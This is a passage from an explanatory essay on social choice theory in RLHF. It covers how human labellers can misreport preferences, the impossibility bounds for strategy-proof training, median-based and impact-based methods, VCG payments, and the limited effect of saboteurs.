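Suppose response a has 0.5 units each of detail and warmth, while b has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. One labeller values only detail and another only warmth, both at 1 per unit. The total value is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so Pessimistic Social Welfare picks a, which is worth 0.5 to the first labeller. If she claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the reported total for a falls to 0.5, so the method picks b, which is worth 0.75 to her.

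The same lie works under MaxMin-RLHF if the other labellers' weights are suitable. Suppose her colleague values detail and warmth at 0.5 each. Honestly, a is worth 0.5 to both of them, while b is worth only 0.375 to him, so the method picks a. After her lie, a seems worthless to her and b wins. (If the policy can mix the two responses, it gives b four-sevenths of the time, and she still gains.)

A labeller who lies can harm the others far more than she benefits. Suppose ten labellers each get 1 from response a because it is accurate. An eleventh doesn't care about accuracy but gets 0.01 from b, which mentions her favourite software library. Response b is also 1.1 units longer, but nobody cares about length. If she claims to value length at 10 per unit, b seems to be worth 11 and a 10. The model learns to give b, and total welfare falls from 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an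 example like this to prove that one strategic labeller can destroy almost all the achievable welfare under Pessimistic Social Welfare, even with unlimited data.

Labellers don't report their weights directly, but they can still exaggerate them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, stronger preferences produce more consistent choices, so the eleventh labeller can exaggerate her weight on length just by picking the longer response every time. A developer could prevent this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same size, but the lie about warmth would still work.

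### At most 1/k of the achievable welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, no strategy-proof algorithm can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare, however much data it has. With 20 labellers, the guarantee is at most 5%.

The proof turns a training algorithm into a voting rule:

1. Take any election with $k$ voters. Create one prompt with one response for each candidate, and give each response a feature of its own, so that labellers can value the responses in any way.
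2. Let each labeller stand for one voter. She values that voter's first choice at 1, the second choice at just under 1, and the rest at almost nothing, in the voter's order.
3. Run the training algorithm and elect the candidate whose response it picks. If labellers can't gain by lying to the algorithm, voters can't gain by lying under this rule.
4. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the rule must have a dictator or allow at most two candidates to win.

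If a dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the others share a favourite that she ranks second, the algorithm can pick a response worth about 1 in total when another is worth nearly $k$. If only two candidates can ever win, everyone may rank two others above them, and the winner can be worth almost nothing.

Choosing at random doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose $k$ labellers each have a different favourite but all rank the same response second. Picking a labeller at random and using their favourite gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice is worth nearly $k$. A rule that gives labellers no reason to lie could also choose between two fixed responses, but if there are many possible second choices, the pair will rarely include the shared one.

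This part of the proof needs more responses than labellers, and a language model can easily generate that many. When there are few responses, strategyproof rules can do better. If no response has negative value, picking one of six at random guarantees a sixth of the best welfare for any number of labellers. Under the same condition, random dictatorship with $k$ labellers guarantees $1/k$ of the best welfare, because each labeller gets her favourite with that probability. The bound therefore can't be tightened.

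### Taking the median of the labellers' weights

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict which policies are possible and propose an algorithm called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's recorded choices most probable. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from her own comparisons.
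2. Add a margin of error, which gives a range of plausible weights for each labeller.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Do this for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The last step avoids policies that look good only because of estimation errors. With $d$ features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the most that labeller $i$ can gain by lying is

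$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_i$ is large if her comparisons reveal little about some of the possible policies. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Results about learning from fixed data usually require good coverage only of the best policy, but a lie could steer training towards any policy, so here the comparisons must cover them all.

If everyone is honest, the bound on the loss in average welfare per labeller is about

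$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. The second term makes large panels expensive. To double the number of labellers without increasing it, each labeller must make four times as many comparisons, so the developer needs eight times as many in total.

The first term is supposed to measure what the group loses by using medians instead of averages. It shrinks as more labellers join, because the proof assumes that the median approaches the average. That assumption holds if labellers' weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of labellers value a feature at 1 and 40% value it at −2. In a large group the median is 1 and the average is −0.2, so the algorithm promotes a feature that lowers total welfare. The claim that the algorithm converges to the best policy therefore needs an extra assumption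 about how the labellers differ.

The algorithm is only approximately strategy-proof because estimation error can make a labeller who likes a feature appear to dislike it. She can reduce this risk by exaggerating how much she likes the feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this exaggeration doesn't worsen their bound on welfare, because it makes her preferences clearer.

### Why the possible policies must form a box

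Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the policies by assuming that their achievable average features fill a hyperrectangle, which is a box with any number of dimensions. If the features are length and warmth, any achievable average length must be possible with any achievable average warmth. For example, some policy must produce outputs that are, on average, as long and as cold as possible.

When the feasible set is a box, the best policy for a given set of weights puts each feature at its maximum if its weight is positive and at its minimum if the weight is negative. Each feature is then a yes-or-no item, and the sign of its median weight is the result of a majority vote on it, so with unlimited data the algorithm is majority voting on each feature. This is strategy-proof for the same reason that majority voting on bundles is strategy-proof when every section of the Cartesian decomposition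 contains a single item. In both cases, the decision on one item leaves all the choices on the others open.

The coding agent doesn't satisfy this condition. It can't delete tables more often than it makes backups, so its possible averages form a triangle. Ruth values the backup at −2 and the deletion at 3. Suppose one colleague values them at −3 and 1, and another at 2 and 1. The medians are −2 for the backup and 1 for the deletion, so doing both appears to be worth −1 and the agent does neither. If Ruth falsely reports a value of 0 for the backup, its median rises to 0 and the agent does both, which is worth 1 to her.

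The same restriction applies to each project, so averaging over many projects doesn't turn the triangle into a box. Features of text also often conflict, since a response can't be both as brief and as detailed as possible. A developer would have to choose features that vary independently, and these may not be the ones people care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their results to agents that take several steps and are rated on whole trajectories, but the extension needs the same assumption.

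### Measuring a model by its impact

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require features to vary independently. The model it studies chooses between two options on each query, and its choice on one query doesn't restrict its choices on the others. People again value options by weighted sums of features. For most of the analysis, people report their weights directly, so that part doesn't address how to estimate weights from labels.

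The impact of a model is the average change in features that it produces, compared with tossing a coin for every query. If the options in query $z$ differ in their features by $\alpha_z$, and the model picks the first option with probability $p_z$, its impact is

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\alpha_z\right].$$

Suppose half the queries offer one extra unit of detail and the other half offer one extra unit of caution. A model that chooses extra detail 90% of the time and extra caution 30% of the time has an impact of 0.2 on detail and −0.1 on caution. Someone who values detail at 3 and caution at 1 gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 more per query than from coin tosses.

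The possible impacts form a convex shape called the impact space, with coin-tossing at its centre. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can produce any impact strictly inside this shape. Models with the same impact are equally good for each person, even if they answer particular queries differently.

They also restate strategy-proofness in terms of menus. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when each person in effect gets her favourite impact from a menu that depends only on what the others report. Her own report can't change the menu, so she gains nothing by misreporting.

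One family of such rules is voting by issues. The group votes on each query separately, and extra votes for an option never make the model less likely to choose it. Majority voting on every query is an example. As with majority voting on unconstrained bundles, nobody has a reason to lie. This holds even if more detail always means less brevity, since people vote on the two options as they are.

The strategy-proofness of voting by issues depends on each query having only two options, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem can apply to a single query with three or more. Voting by issues therefore suits a system that chooses between two prepared answers better than one that writes its own answers.

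### One model in place of a lottery

Random dictatorship also belongs to this family. For each query, the system draws a person at random and follows her choice. Doing this literally would require a separate model of each person's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one model with fixed parameters can give everyone the same expected welfare as random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, because the randomness in the model's answers replaces the random draw of a person.

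Random dictatorship can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose one person values an option at 10 more than the alternative, and four others value it at 1 less. Always choosing that option produces a total value 3 higher than a coin toss. Under random dictatorship, the model chooses it only 20% of the time, and the total is 1.8 lower than from a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can't guarantee any positive share of the best achievable welfare, unless the welfare measure counts only one person. The $1/k$ guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires values that are never negative.

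They then used real choices from four data sets to estimate the loss, giving everyone the same chance of being drawn. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people who prefer each option.

| Data set | What people chose between | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Two language-model responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
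| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups to save from an accident | 41 points | 41.8% |

The Community Alignment figure comes from 2,387 annotators who had each made at least 20 comparisons. Random dictatorship performed worse where people disagreed more, but its losses were never close to total. Cases where a minority feels strongly and the majority opposes it only weakly seem to be less common in these data than in the worst case.

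The Moral Machine result is the weakest. In a test on 200 annotators, the fitted preferences predicted only 60% of held-out choices, and the predicted probabilities were less accurate overall than assigning 50% to every option. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be noise. The share of held-out choices predicted was 74.5% in Community Alignment and 87.8% in the kidney data.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also checked whether weighted sums describe people's choices well enough. Adding squared features improved both measures of predictive accuracy only for the kidney data, where leaving them out would have reduced welfare by about 1%. The experiments treat the recorded choices as honest, so they measure the welfare lost by using a strategy-proof rule, not the harm that lying does under other rules.

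### When pooled labels give no reason to lie

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, is strategy-proof in a limiting case. The apparent conflict with the finding that RLHF methods can be manipulated arises mainly because the developer uses the fitted rewards differently in the two settings.

We can see this in the earlier profile, in which three labellers rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. Suppose one of A's supporters values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, and is considering claiming that she prefers C to B.

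If the developer trains the model to always give the response with the highest reward, her lie helps her. With honest labels, B ranks first, as it does under the Borda count, and she values it at 1. Her lie lowers B's score enough to tie it with A, and a random choice between them gives her an average value of 1.5. If another of A's supporters tells the same lie, A wins outright.

Now suppose the deployed model chooses between two of the three responses at a time, with each pair equally common, and follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities. On average, it is as good for her as a system that answers each query by copying a randomly chosen labeller. She gets about 1.27 per query if she is honest and 1.20 if she lies, because lying affects her average only by making C replace B a little more often.

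When the model always gives the best-scoring response, a small change in one response's score can change the winner. When it instead picks each response with probability proportional to its votes, each label slightly raises the chance of the response it supports, so a false label works against the person who gives it.

The result needs three other conditions:

- The training queries must be as common in training as they are in use.
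- Each labeller must always pick the option she prefers.
- Her values must be a weighted sum of the same features that the reward model uses.

The last condition matters because a reward model also applies each label to similar queries. If labellers care only about the features in the model, the effects on those queries cancel out in their average welfare. But a labeller who also cares about something the features omit might get a better answer on one query by giving a false label on another.

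If labellers sometimes waver, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Someone who picks her preferred option 73% of the time would do better to pick it 90% of the time, and better still 99%. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that there is no best exaggeration, because a stronger one always helps a little more. It's debatable whether this is lying, since the labeller only becomes more consistent in choosing what she prefers. People who are already more decisive have less to gain from exaggerating.

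Most developers don't want a model to give each answer in proportion to its share of the votes, and the last stage of RLHF usually makes answers with slightly higher reward much more likely. The more strongly a developer optimises for the reward, the more an annotator can change the model's answers by misreporting a well-chosen preference.

### Payments and weights

A developer who wants to maximise welfare can charge people for their influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward for every response. The provider maximises the total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. The rewards can't be negative, and the provider scales them so that each group's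 highest reward is 1 or its rewards add up to 1.

Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, a group almost always has a reason to misreport. A group that prefers some responses to others and gives none of them a reward of zero can gain by understating the value of its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report.

Suppose two groups of one person each rate responses X and Y. The first values X at 1 and Y at 0.5, and the second has the opposite values. The initial model gives each response half the time, and training penalizes KL divergence from that model with a weight of 1. If both groups are honest, the model stays at 50–50 and each group gets an expected value of 0.75. If only the first group misreports, saying that Y is worth 0, the model gives X 62% of the time and that group's expected value rises to 0.81.

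Sun and colleagues remove this incentive by extending the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the general form of the Clarke tax. Each group pays for the loss its report causes the others, and that loss now includes the penalty for moving away from the initial model. In the example, the first group pays about 0.03 for an honest report and about 0.12 for the false one. Lying gains the group 0.06 in value but adds 0.09 to its payment, so it does better by reporting honestly. Sun and colleagues also prove that the incentive to lie stays small when the reported rewards contain small errors, and report that experiments with trained language models support their results.

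This could work for clients who already pay for a shared service. It's less suitable for labellers, whom developers pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider payments impractical in many applications.

Another approach is to give some labellers more weight than others. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan in which labellers give feedback one after another. The system combines their feedback in a weighted average, learns over time who is most accurate, and adjusts the weights to reward truthful reports. This makes sense if the labellers are estimating something that has a right answer, such as whether a program works, but not if they want different things, because then no labeller is more accurate than another. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that the method assumes labellers care about the estimated rewards, when they more plausibly care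 about how the final model behaves.

Adjusting weights can also create new reasons to lie. Under random dictatorship with unequal weights, people have no incentive to lie only if their reports don't affect those weights. Otherwise, a labeller might gain influence by answering as she expects the others to answer, then use that influence later.

When exact strategy-proofness requires giving up too much, a developer can try to estimate how much people could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research on auctions that does this during training. A program searches for the most profitable lie for each participant, and training penalises the auction rule for the gain, called the regret. If the search is too weak, it misses profitable lies, and the rule seems harder to manipulate than it is. The paper lists robustness to strategic manipulation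 among the field's open problems.

### Strategy, error and sabotage

Labels can be wrong without being strategic. In the kidney data, 23% of comparisons repeated a question the person had already seen, and people gave inconsistent answers to about 7% of those. Random errors like these tend to cancel out as a developer collects more labels, but strategic labels don't, because they all push the model in the same direction.

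Consistency checks can catch careless labellers but not necessarily strategic ones. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a strategic labeller answers exactly as an honest person with different tastes would. A developer who sees only the labels can't tell the two apart, and if she removes unusual labellers, she will also remove honest people with unusual preferences.

Sabotage is different because a saboteur wants the model to be bad. A strategy-proof rule doesn't stop her, since she can honestly vote for the worst option every time. The important question is how much one person can change. With 1,000 equally weighted labellers, random dictatorship lets her decide 0.1% of the answers. Under a median rule with plenty of data, she can change a feature only if the others are almost evenly divided on it. Some research on corrupted feedback takes this approach, assuming that a certain fraction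 of the data is false regardless of the reason.

The theorems show what a strategic labeller could achieve, but not how many labellers try. Someone who labels a few hundred pairs among many thousands, for a model she will never use, has little to gain from working out how to misreport her preferences. The incentive is stronger for a member of a small panel, or for a department that will use the model every day. It may be strongest for a public leaderboard voter who has a stake in a model's success and can recognise it, since she can vote for it regardless of what it answers.

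A developer could test for strategic behaviour by telling a random half of the labellers that their choices will shape a model they are going to use. Strategy could explain any difference between the two halves' answers to the same questions, but people may also think harder when the result matters to them. The developer would therefore need to check whether the labellers' answers changed in ways that would help them get the result they want, such as ranking a strong rival to their favourite response below one that nobody likes.
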